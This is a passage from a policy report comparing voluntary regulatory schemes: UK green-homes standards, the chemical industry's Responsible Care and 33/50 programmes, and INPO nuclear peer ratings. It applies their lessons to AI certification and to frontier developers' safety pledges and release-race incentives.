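The coalition government that took office in 2010 wanted to reduce regulation and decided to withdraw the Code after reviewing the many overlapping standards for new homes. By then the building regulations had caught up with much of what the Code required on energy and water. In *Buildings and the environment*, Shapps had also insisted that zero carbon had to be introduced in ways that were "cost effective" and protected the viability of house building.

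Some environmentally committed designers agreed that the Code had faults, complaining that builders installed water recycling systems or home offices to collect points, whether or not anyone would use them. Other experts objected that without the Code, no policy would cover ecology or the sustainability of materials, and it had no obvious successor. Greenwood and Congreve conclude that the government's streamlining weakened the rules, although it could have simplified them without doing so.

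In March 2015 the government still said it was committed to zero carbon homes from 2016. The newly elected Conservative government scrapped the target within months, so there was never a zero carbon standard for small sites to be exempt from.

### What the dates achieved

The 2010 regulations met the first target date, cutting permitted emissions by 25% from the 2006 level as planned. They applied to every builder, including the small ones who had never heard of the Code.

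The second step took effect late, in April 2014, and was much smaller than planned. Senedd Research's *Zero-Carbon Homes* puts the improvement at 6% over the 2010 standard. If a home could emit 100 units under the 2006 rules, the 2010 rules allowed 75 and the 2013 plan would have allowed 56. The actual limit was about 70.5, so the step achieved less than a quarter of its planned reduction.

Even the rules that became law took time to affect what builders did. Greenwood and Congreve report that developers with old planning permissions were still building to the 2010 or even the 2006 regulations.

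The third step never happened, but preparing for it may have helped. Many of the people Greenwood and colleagues interviewed said the Code and the target promoted innovation, and builders learned to meet the Level 4 energy standard through better construction, without solar panels. The target doesn't explain all of the fall in costs, because solar panels also became common on existing homes.

There is little sign that the 2016 target led private builders to adopt its standard early. Final certificates at Levels 5 and 6 fell from 359 in 2012–13 to 69 in 2013–14. The fall might mean that builders had stopped believing in the target, but one large development can change numbers this small. In June 2014 alone, 393 homes received interim certificates at Level 5, more than in any full year since the Code began.

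## Responsible Care and the 33/50 programme in the chemical industry

Researchers have compared members and non-members of two voluntary schemes in the American chemical industry. Responsible Care is a code of conduct that the industry's main trade association adopted in 1989. The 33/50 programme, which ran from 1991 to 1995, was a government scheme with dated numerical targets. The comparisons rely on the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register kept by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Since 1987, manufacturers that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical have had to report how much each plant releases, whether or not they belong to a voluntary scheme. Companies supply the figures themselves.

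### A code as a condition of membership

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of American chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people who did not live near a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little on its own to protect its reputation.

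The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 180 or so members made most of the industry's output, required every member to adopt Responsible Care. The code applied to all existing members at once, and a firm that disliked it had to leave. Leaving was not a heavy penalty because non-members also benefit from a trade association's lobbying, as Nash points out in a chapter on such codes.

The code contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects from emergency response to waste, but did not specify results. It required "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases without giving an amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a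 "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited the penalties that competitors could impose on one another, and the association had never expelled a member for breaking the code.

### Who belonged and whether they improved

King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. The number of firms in Responsible Care rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

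Members tended to be large firms with well-known names that specialised in chemicals. They polluted more than similar firms outside the scheme and worked in dirtier branches of the industry. This seems to reflect the trade association's existing membership rather than adverse selection. Most members had probably not joined for the label, since Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, count 126 member firms in 1988, before the code existed. King and Lenox also found little evidence that later entrants were dirtier than existing members, or that cleaner firms were leaving.

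Responsible Care members did not improve faster than non-members. After adjusting for size, sector and starting emissions, King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly. They then compared each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms, such as older equipment, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this second test relies on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it provides little evidence about those that belonged throughout. The two results are good evidence that the code did not bring a large improvement, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

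The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to non-members. They also accept that members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier.

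Their main explanation is free riding by members, which customers could not easily detect without outside checks. After an accident, a free rider could also cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

### Correcting for the choice to join

As with Cyber Essentials, firms that choose to join may differ from the rest, but here the difference could bias estimates of the code's effect in either direction. The code would look more effective than it was if companies already planning to modernise joined, and less effective if companies joined to protect their image because they found pollution hard to reduce.

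Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with this by looking for influences on a firm's decision to join that should not directly affect emissions at the plant under study. They give the example of Dow Chemical joining partly because of political pressure over a plant in New Jersey. That pressure gives Dow no direct reason to change its Louisiana plant, so a change in that plant's emissions is more likely to result from membership. The method fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to its other plants, because the pressure would then affect the Louisiana plant's emissions in a way that doesn't depend on membership.

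A simple comparison of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 showed that members' plants emitted about 20% more pollution per employee than others. The correction reduced the gap to between 3% and 5%, which was not statistically significant. The main estimate was consistent with anything from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The final version of the analysis, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The estimate depends on the sample and the method, but neither version supports the claim that the code reduced pollution.

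The code may have done more for safety than for emissions. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion study of 2,963 plants, estimated that membership made accidents less likely. One plausible reason is that firms had their own incentive to follow the safety practices, since an explosion can destroy equipment and lead to lawsuits, while emissions within the legal limit cost a company very little.

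### Outside audits from 2005

King and Lenox concluded that a code like this probably needs "informed outsiders" who can check members and impose penalties. The association was already moving that way. It answered their criticism by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

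*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an early draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), describes how the checks developed. In 1996 the association introduced a voluntary peer review, which did not check for legal violations or examine emission levels. By 2002 government rules covered 75% of the code's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. The association then redesigned the scheme and made certification compulsory. Accredited auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company has to renew its certificate every three years. The audits began in 2005, and every member had to complete one by the end of 2007.

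The draft found that members' emissions fell relative to those of other plants after 2005. But the published version, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

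These results depend less than the earlier ones on which firms wanted to be audited, because the association imposed audits on all its members at once and a firm could avoid them only by leaving. They still don't prove that the audits had no effect, especially on accidents, which are too rare for the studies to detect a small change.

The result for emissions also casts some doubt on Potoski and Prakash's suggestion that outside audits explain why plants with ISO 14001 certificates comply better with the law, because Responsible Care modelled its audits on that standard. However, a plant can obey the law without reducing its emissions. Responsible Care's auditors check that a company has a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but do not require any particular level of emissions.

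### The 33/50 targets

The 33/50 programme set a target and let companies choose how to meet it. EPA (1999) set out the programme's final record. The agency aimed to cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The total included waste sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal, but not waste sent for recycling or burned for energy. A company could therefore lower the total by moving waste into those two categories.

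No company had to meet the national target by itself. Participants could set their own goals and dates, or make a general commitment without a number, and they faced no penalty for dropping out. In return for taking part, they received publicity and certificates of appreciation. Innes and Sam (2008) note that the EPA described participation as "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would not face extra scrutiny for staying out or receive leniency for joining.

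In March 1991 the EPA began writing to chief executives, starting with the companies that released the most. It eventually invited about 7,500 of the 10,167 eligible companies, and 1,294 joined, or 13% of those eligible. Participants nevertheless accounted for 62% of the 1988 releases, because the EPA had concentrated on the biggest polluters and 64% of them joined, compared with fewer than 14% of the smaller companies.

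Anyone could follow progress in the Toxics Release Inventory, which covered both participants and non-participants. Releases were 40% below the 1988 baseline in 1992 and reached the target of a 50% reduction in 1994, a year early. Of the 779 companies whose pledges the EPA could measure against that baseline, 593 met them. There is much less information about progress on the White House AI commitments of 2023, which had no baseline.

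### How much the existing trend explains

A target can be met even if it changes nothing. Suppose that a country's factories release 100 tonnes of a chemical a year, and that new technology is already reducing this by 10% a year. The government announces targets of a 33% cut after four years and a 50% cut after seven. If nobody does anything more, releases will be

*100 × 0.9^4 = 66 tonnes* after four years and

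*100 × 0.9^7 = 48 tonnes* after seven.

The country meets both targets, and the government can announce a success.

Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by about 8% a year between 1988 and 1990, before the EPA had invited any companies to join the programme. At that rate, releases would have been 28% below their 1988 level in 1992 and 44% below it in 1995. The actual reductions were 40% and 55%, so the decline sped up.

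Part of the reason was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, under which the United States banned production of two of the 17 chemicals from 1996. Excluding those two, the earlier trend would have produced a 46% cut by 1995, and the actual cut was 50%. These projections may overstate the cuts the trend would have produced, because they extrapolate five years from two years of data and companies usually make the easiest cuts first.

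The EPA emphasised that participants cut releases by 64% between 1988 and 1995, compared with 40% for non-participants, but its figures for 1990 make this less impressive.

| | Releases in 1988 (million pounds) | 1990 | 1995 | Average yearly fall, 1988–90 | Average yearly fall, 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants, 17 chemicals | 935 | 743 | 338 | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| Non-participants, 17 chemicals | 562 | 522 | 335 | 3.6% | 8.5% |
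| All companies, other listed chemicals | 2,524 | 2,163 | 1,617 | 7.4% | 5.7% |

Before the 33/50 programme began, the companies that later joined were reducing their releases three times as fast as other companies. Both groups then sped up, the non-participants by slightly more. The programme may have had no effect, or it may have influenced companies that never joined, since most of them had received a letter from the EPA.

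The last row of the table is more favourable to the programme. After 1990, progress slowed on other chemicals but accelerated on the targeted ones, from about 8.5% a year to nearly 10%, even excluding the two ozone-depleting chemicals. But the EPA had chosen the targeted chemicals because they were a priority, and many of them faced new federal limits on hazardous air pollutants, so companies might have dealt with them first even without the programme.

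### Why researchers disagree about 33/50

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical firms from 1991 to 1993. After correcting for the fact that firms chose whether to join, they found that participation significantly reduced releases. Participation also lowered firms' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability, so joining may have been a reasonable business decision.

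Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, disagreed. (This is Neha Khanna; Madhu Khanna co-wrote the paper with Damon.) They studied invited firms in 19 industry groups up to 1995 and attributed the whole decline to a trend independent of the programme. According to Innes and Sam, the effect that Khanna and Damon found disappears once the analysis allows for changes that affected all firms in the same year. Otherwise, the analysis can credit the programme with reductions that firms were making generally. This objection is serious because the trend was so steep.

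Later work looked at individual plants. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, also found the programme ineffective, but had to assume that every plant took part if its parent company did. Some companies joined without any of their plants making a separate commitment. If many of those plants did nothing, counting them as participants would hide real reductions at the others.

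Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, obtained records of which plants had made their own commitments. Among 2,034 plants belonging to 197 participating companies, those with a commitment reduced their releases no more than the rest. This is good evidence that a plant's own commitment made little difference, but it can't rule out an effect of the parent company's pledge, because every plant's parent had joined.

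Bi and Khanna, in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), also used plant records, but their comparison group included plants whose parent companies had not joined. They found significantly faster reductions among participants, and a weaker effect when they measured participation by company. Their comparison can detect the effect of a company-wide pledge, but it is more easily biased by differences between companies that joined and those that didn't.

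The EPA could have avoided much of this argument by inviting a random half of the eligible companies first. Researchers could then have compared the invited companies, whether or not they joined, with the rest, because only chance would have determined which companies were invited. The agency instead began with the largest polluters, which was a sensible way to reduce pollution quickly but made the programme's effect much harder to measure.

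## Peer ratings of nuclear plants in the United States

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private body that American utilities set up in 1979 to inspect and grade their nuclear plants. Every utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. Like Responsible Care, it was created after a disaster, but INPO sends teams to inspect each plant instead of relying on members' own reports. It does not publish the grades.

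### Why every operator joined

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a combination of human error, equipment failure and design problems. Companies cancelled 100 planned plants afterwards, according to Wallace (2011) in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*. A careful operator could lose its future business because of a careless operator's accident, which is why Rees titled his history of the industry's reform *Hostages of Each Other*.

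The operators soon acted on this shared interest. After the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*).

A presidential commission on the accident recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence. Utility chief executives had incorporated INPO before the commission released its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*.

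Insurance later made it very hard for operators to stay outside INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site. The NRC notes that only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the operators, provides it. According to Trout, NEIL sells policies only to INPO members. An operator that left INPO would therefore have to find another insurer or break the NRC's rules. No law requires membership, but INPO's 100% uptake is not purely voluntary.

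### How a plant gets its grade

In 1991, INPO evaluated each plant about every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. By 2010 the interval was about two years. The teams combine INPO's staff with experts from other power companies, who then take ideas back to their own plants. About 13,000 experts had taken part by 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. INPO now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry, according to Gallier's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

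The evaluators watch people work and compare what they see with INPO's objectives, which go beyond the legal minimum. Each company decides how to meet the objectives. At one plant in 1985, the team found that managers spent too little time observing and coaching their staff, and recommended that the managers visit the control room and maintenance areas more often.

The team presents its findings to the company's top executives at an exit meeting. INPO also gives the plant an overall grade on a five-point scale, where 5 is the worst. A poor grade brings extra visits and an earlier evaluation. It can also raise the plant's insurance premiums, because NEIL considers the grade when setting them.

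INPO has no legal power over the utilities, so it relies mainly on their chief executives to put pressure on one another. The NRC can fine a company, order a plant to shut down or revoke its licence. Its inspectors may read INPO's reports at the plant, but the agency's rules in 1991 barred them from taking copies or basing regulatory action on the reports.

An effective private inspector can tempt a regulator to inspect less. In 1981 the NRC carried out ten special inspections of plant management. It then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar, more comprehensive work. In 1991 GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But in 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, justified plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*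 (Camacho, 2026). Fewer NRC inspections could weaken INPO too, because operators listen to INPO partly to avoid tougher regulation.

### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, was an INPO member that did not improve. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a letter to the company's board, and the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

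INPO found declining performance in December 1984 and gave the plant a 5 a year later. Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", then wrote again because the company's managers had been defensive. In April 1986 an INPO team made a follow-up visit, and Pate met the two top executives privately. The grade improved to 4 after an October evaluation. The NRC had similar concerns, and its chairman also met the chief executive that November.

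On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on duty. Witnesses later told the company's investigators about video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. INPO's evaluators had correctly identified weak supervision, but six engineers from General Electric exposed the operators' conduct. The company running the plant had hired the engineers to make the operators more professional, and they went to the NRC after its managers failed to fix the problem. Operators can easily stay awake while an evaluation team is visiting, so people who work at a plant every day may notice things that a periodic inspection misses.

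In September 1987 INPO gave the plant another 5. The company's managers still blamed the operators, while Pate thought the problem began at headquarters. In a letter of January 1988, he called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and recommended bringing in new managers from outside. He also openly asked the company, in the letter, to show it to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. This contradicts Trout's description of the episode as INPO leaking information to the regulator to get executives fired.

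Austin told the NRC on 29 January that the letter raised no new substantive issues. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), he resigned on 3 February, after the letter had become public. The NRC (1988) recorded that by April the company had a new chief executive, who told the regulator that the shutdown order had been necessary.

Peer pressure alone had failed for more than two years before the shutdown. The letter probably helped remove the company's leaders, but they were under other pressure too. The plant had been shut for ten months, and the state's consumer advocate was contesting the company's attempt to charge customers for replacement power, according to the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987). In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some other companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific safety problems.

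### The training deadline

INPO also accredits training programmes for operators and other plant staff. In 1982 Congress directed the NRC to issue rules or guidance on training, and in February 1984 the agency's staff proposed a binding rule. According to the NRC's history *Training and Qualification*, INPO's retiring president warned that the rule would halt most of the industry's own accreditation work.

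The industry instead promised to have ten programmes at each site ready for accreditation by a fixed date. In 1985 the NRC agreed to postpone its rule for two years while it watched the results. Pate added that INPO would publicly name any utility that missed its deadlines.

The NRC's history gives the date as the end of 1985, but *The 2-Year Evaluation on Implementation of the Commission Policy Statement* (Stello, 1987) gives it as 31 December 1986. The later date is more likely to be right, because Stello was the NRC's senior manager and was reporting to the commissioners on whether the industry had kept this promise.

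All 610 programmes at the 61 sites were "ready" by the deadline, by the industry's chosen measure. However, "ready" meant only that INPO had accepted the site's evaluation of its own training. By the time of Stello's report in May 1987, INPO's accrediting board had approved 369 programmes (60%), and only 17 plants had all ten of their programmes accredited.

Accreditation did not visibly improve results in the NRC's licensing exams. Between October 1985 and December 1986, 88% of candidates at accredited plants with pressurised-water reactors, the more common type, passed the operating test, compared with 89% at other plants. Stello did not think this showed that accreditation was useless, because many of the other plants were about to be accredited and some candidates at accredited plants had trained before accreditation. NRC staff saw better training departments and new facilities, but found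 weaknesses at both accredited and unaccredited plants.

The industry was trying to avoid a binding rule and delayed one for much longer than two years. In 1990 a federal court held that the NRC's policy statements did not satisfy the 1982 law, because Congress had required mandatory training standards. The NRC issued a rule in 1993 and treated programmes that met INPO's accreditation criteria as complying with it, so the industry's early preparation influenced the rule.

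### Whether the grades made plants safer

American plants became much more reliable after INPO began. Its chief executive, Jim Ellis, gave figures on their reliability to the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010.

| Measure | 1980s | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output, as a share of the maximum | 63% | 91% |
| Automatic shutdowns per reactor per year | About 7 | None at the average reactor |
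| Routine radiation exposure of workers | Six times the 2010 level | One-sixth of the 1980s level |

These figures cannot show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator belonged to INPO, so members could not be compared with non-members, as they could for Responsible Care. The NRC changed its requirements after the accident, and operators gained experience. Operators also had financial reasons to improve. An INPO executive puts the cost of recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown at about $10 million.

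Camacho reports that a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. This supports INPO's case, but the findings depend on the model's assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

The absence of another serious accident is weaker evidence than it seems. Before Three Mile Island, American plants had run for about 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year) without a major accident. Suppose the true risk was one accident in 4,000 reactor-years and never changed. The chance of at least one accident in the first 400 would be

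*1 − e^(−0.1) = 10%*,

and the chance of none in the next 4,000 would be

*e^(−1) = 37%*.

The industry could therefore have been unlucky before 1979 and fairly lucky afterwards. A better test would check whether plants with poor grades later had more incidents, and whether they improved faster than similar plants with slightly better grades. Outside researchers cannot easily run this test while the grades are secret.

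### Candour and disclosure

INPO officials told GAO that publishing the reports would make utilities less open with evaluators. A company worried about its reputation might aim only to meet the legal requirements, and the public might misread a report that lists every shortfall from a standard of excellence. The concern is reasonable because evaluators depend on staff to admit mistakes that an inspector might never find.

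Despite the confidentiality, Philadelphia Electric's executives were defensive in private meetings and at first refused to show INPO the evidence from their own investigation. People living near Peach Bottom had no way to learn from INPO that the plant had received the lowest grade. Confidentiality may still have helped at plants with more cooperative managers.

Secrecy also reduced what the public learned from the regulator. INPO sends its members warnings about equipment failures and mistakes at other plants. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to issue a public notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The NRC issued about 180 notices over the same period. GAO recommended that the NRC issue public notices regardless of what INPO had done, which would inform the public without revealing any plant's grade.

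Another compromise would keep detailed findings private but reveal when a company misses a deadline or repeatedly fails to fix a serious problem. INPO accepted part of this approach when it promised to name utilities that were late with their training programmes.

### How closely frontier AI resembles nuclear power

Many researchers draw on nuclear safety when writing about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals based on nuclear liability law, safety thresholds, and accident and near-miss reporting. Trout, who works at AIUC, makes a more direct comparison with INPO.

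| Condition | Nuclear operators in the 1980s | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Small industry | Yes, with 61 sites in 1986 | Yes, with perhaps half a dozen companies |
| Shared reputation | Yes, as Three Mile Island showed | Probably |
| Regulator that licenses operation | Yes | Not in the United States |
| Common insurer | Yes, for property | No |
| Direct competition | Little, since most utilities were local monopolies | Intense |

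Trout argues that AI developers have the same reason to police one another as nuclear operators did. But each developer also has a strong incentive to cut corners, because it benefits from releasing a model sooner while its competitors bear much of the damage to the industry's reputation.

Competition also makes peer evaluation harder. A utility in the 1980s could let another company's engineers into its control room without losing customers to them. An AI developer that let in a competitor's engineers might show them how to build a better model. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum as a possible start but thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor, so no common evaluator compares them.

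Trout proposes a law requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer whose members would elect its board. The history of nuclear power suggests the design of the insurance would matter a great deal. Before Three Mile Island, operators already had liability insurance from another insurer, and a 1975 change in the law made them share the cost of one another's largest accidents. Neither led them to create anything like INPO. Trout concludes that mutuals are better at getting companies to cooperate, which is plausible. But NEIL, INPO and tougher regulation all followed the same accident, so their effects are hard to separate.

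New reactor companies may be a closer parallel to AI developers than the utilities of 1979, since many are start-ups working on unproven technology. They have been slower than the utilities were to join INPO. In April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, although another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo, one of the companies that had not committed to joining, said it was too early to commit until the NRC decided how to oversee small commercial reactors.

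## What makes small builders and large developers adopt

Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, while only about one in thirty British employers holds Cyber Essentials. The schemes also differ in size, dates and backers.

| Scheme | Eligible firms | Tiers | Dates | Endorsed by | Uptake | Main driver | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Not defined | None | None | White House | 16 companies | Government invitation | Average disclosure score of 53% |
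| Seoul commitments (2024) | Not defined | Each company sets its own | February 2025 | Governments at the summit | 20 signed, 12 published by March 2025 | Government invitation | Some companies later weakened their frameworks |
| White House Accord (2026) | Not defined | None | December 2026, January 2027 | White House | 6 companies | Government pressure | Too early to tell |
| EU Code, safety chapter | About 5 to 15 | Each company sets its own | August 2025, August 2026 | European Commission | 6 of 7 large American developers | Legal advantage | Too early to tell |
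| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that uses AI | One | None | ISO and IEC | No count | Customers | No study |
| AIUC-1 | Tens of thousands or more | One | None | Cloud Security Alliance, AICPA | At least 4 companies | Marketing to businesses | No study |
| Cyber Essentials | About 1.4 million employers | Two | None nationally | Government, employers' groups, insurers | 3.3% | Contracts | Fewer insurance claims, cause uncertain |
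| Code for Sustainable Homes | All house builders | Six | 2010, 2013, 2016 | Government, builders' federation | 197,851 homes, 0.5% at the top two levels | Public funding and planning rules | First date met, last one dropped |
| Responsible Care | About 1,500 | None | Audits by 2007 | Trade association | 160 firms in 1996 | Condition of membership | No clear cut in emissions |
| 33/50 | 10,167 | None | 1992, 1995 | EPA | 13% | Letters and publicity | Targets met, cause disputed |
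| INPO | All nuclear operators | Five grades | Training by the end of 1986 | Utility chief executives | 100% | Insurance, fear of regulation | More reliable plants, cause uncertain |

Uptake tends to be highest where few firms are eligible, but the industries being compared differ in many other ways. Comparisons within one scheme are more informative because all the firms were offered much the same terms. In the 33/50 programme, the biggest polluters were far more likely to join than smaller companies, and Cyber Essentials has a similar gap between large and micro firms.

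### When joining pays

Firms join a voluntary programme, according to Potoski and Prakash, when its benefits offset the costs of joining and of keeping to its standards. For a certificate, this means that a firm should join if

*m × R + G > F + P*.

*R* is the yearly revenue that depends on the certificate, and *m* is the share of that revenue left after direct costs. *G* is any gain from cheaper insurance or a stronger position in court. *F* is the cost of certification, including fees and paperwork, much of which is the same for firms of any size. *P* is the cost of the practices that the firm would not have followed anyway.

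Here is the calculation for two invented companies, each of which keeps 70 cents of every dollar of sales.

| Per year | Ten-person agent builder | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $1.5 million | $10 billion |
| Revenue that depends on the certificate | $30,000 | $100 million |
| Amount kept after direct costs | $21,000 | $70 million |
| Insurance or legal gain | $2,000 | $5 million |
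| **Total gain** | **$23,000** | **$75 million** |
| Certification | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Practices | $20,000 | $50 million |
| **Total cost** | **$70,000** | **$52 million** |

Only the developer should join. Certification accounts for 71% of the builder's cost but only 4% of the developer's. Halving the cost of certification would lower the builder's break-even sales from about $97,000 to $61,000, but the developer's by only 2%. Cheaper audits can therefore change a small builder's decision, but a large developer's decision depends mostly on what the practices cost.

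A procurement requirement encourages adoption by making more of a builder's revenue depend on certification. Suppose a hospital group that spends $200,000 a year with the builder decides to keep only certified suppliers. The builder's gain from the certificate rises to $163,000, so it should apply. If another customer then asks for the same certificate, the builder can keep that business at no extra cost.

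A certification requirement on a small contract can lead a builder to give up the contract instead of certifying. If the hospital group spent only $60,000 a year, certifying would gain the builder $65,000 but cost $70,000, so the builder would do better to lose the customer. A buyer that wants small suppliers to certify therefore has to offer enough business or help pay for certification.

### Whether buyers made SOC 2 compulsory

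Supporters of AI certification often hope that large buyers will push companies to adopt it. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that SOC 2, the auditor's report on a service company's controls, became "effectively mandatory" because large business customers began to require independent evidence of security from their suppliers. They think certification for trustworthy AI could spread the same way, without waiting for a law.

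They cite no data or source for this history. Testing it would require figures on how many suppliers have a SOC 2 report and how many have lost sales for lack of one. Those figures are hard to collect because suppliers normally share the reports only with customers and others who need them.

The claim is plausible for software companies that sell to large businesses, since many of those customers ask for the report, but much less plausible for the whole market. The British government requires Cyber Essentials for some contracts, yet few small firms hold it. A buyer's rule matters only to firms that want to sell to that buyer, and many AI agent builders sell to consumers or to other small firms.

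Buyers also have to agree on which certificates to ask for. If five customers each ask for a different one, a small builder pays the fixed cost five times. SOC 2 may have spread partly because many customers accept the same report. If so, buyers of AI agents have a good reason to settle on one or two certificates.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that certification may change little if buyers care more about price or convenience, so they want it built into procurement, insurance, investment and regulation. They also cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture capital practitioners which suggests that investors may not be ready to use certification. In the survey, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

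### What replaces customer demand for large developers

Customers have less power over frontier developers because they have few alternatives. If no leading developer holds a certificate, a business that insists on one can't buy a leading model. Once one developer is certified, the business can credibly threaten to switch to it, which makes it easier for customers to put pressure on the others.

Until then, adoption has to come mostly from other pressures. Large developers are visible enough that researchers can score each one by name and reporters can ask why it did not sign. Nobody could do this for 100,000 agent builders. Even for large developers, public scrutiny works best on promises that outsiders can check. They can easily see that a developer has no safety framework, but may not learn that it protects its model weights poorly until someone steals them.

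Developers also share a reputation, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island, so each has a reason to want the others to be careful, though it may still hope to be less careful itself.

Governments can add pressure through invitations, investigations and the threat of legislation, but they may have little to offer in return. Coglianese and Nash argue that the EPA faced political risks in rewarding businesses it was supposed to regulate. They predicted that participation would stay low in all but the most inconsequential voluntary environmental programmes. The AI pledges fit this prediction fairly well, since six major companies joined the Accord, which had loose wording and no penalties. INPO does not fit it, because membership was demanding and every operator still joined. But a private insurer gave operators an incentive that the regulator could not easily have offered.

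A single large developer also has far more leverage than a single small builder. Losing one of 100,000 builders has little effect on the scheme, but if one of six frontier developers refuses to join, a large part of the market may be outside it, and the other five may reconsider. The sponsor therefore has a strong reason to write terms that the least willing large developer will accept.

Suppose six developers would agree to at most 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 days of testing before each release. A pledge that all six will sign can require only 10 days each, or 60 in total. A 40-day pledge would attract three companies but produce 120 days of testing. The stricter pledge achieves more if the three companies that don't sign do not speed up, but it leaves the least careful developers free to release first. Leaving a pledge can have the same effect as refusing to sign, because a company can bargain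 for weaker terms by threatening to leave.

### How a race can undo a promise

Even developers that want a safety rule may break it if they expect their rivals to. Suppose two developers promise to spend an extra month testing each new model. The invented figures below show each developer's profit from one round of releases, in millions of dollars.

| | B tests | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 100, B gets 100 | A gets 40, B gets 140 |
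| **A releases early** | A gets 140, B gets 40 | A gets 70, B gets 70 |

Whatever B does, A earns more by releasing early, and B has the same incentive. In a single round, both would therefore break the promise to test. Each would earn $30 million less than if both had kept it, because they would split the same customers and face a higher risk of accidents.

The promise can survive if the developers expect to meet again. Suppose each will keep testing until the other breaks the rule, and then release early forever. Breaking it gains $40 million once but loses $30 million in every later round. A developer will keep its promise if

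*30 × δ / (1 − δ) > 40*,

where *δ* is how much it values profit in the next round relative to profit now. The answer is *δ* > 57%. An ordinary company that releases a model every few months should easily meet this condition. A company that thinks the next model could decide the whole race might not, because it expects later rounds to matter very little.

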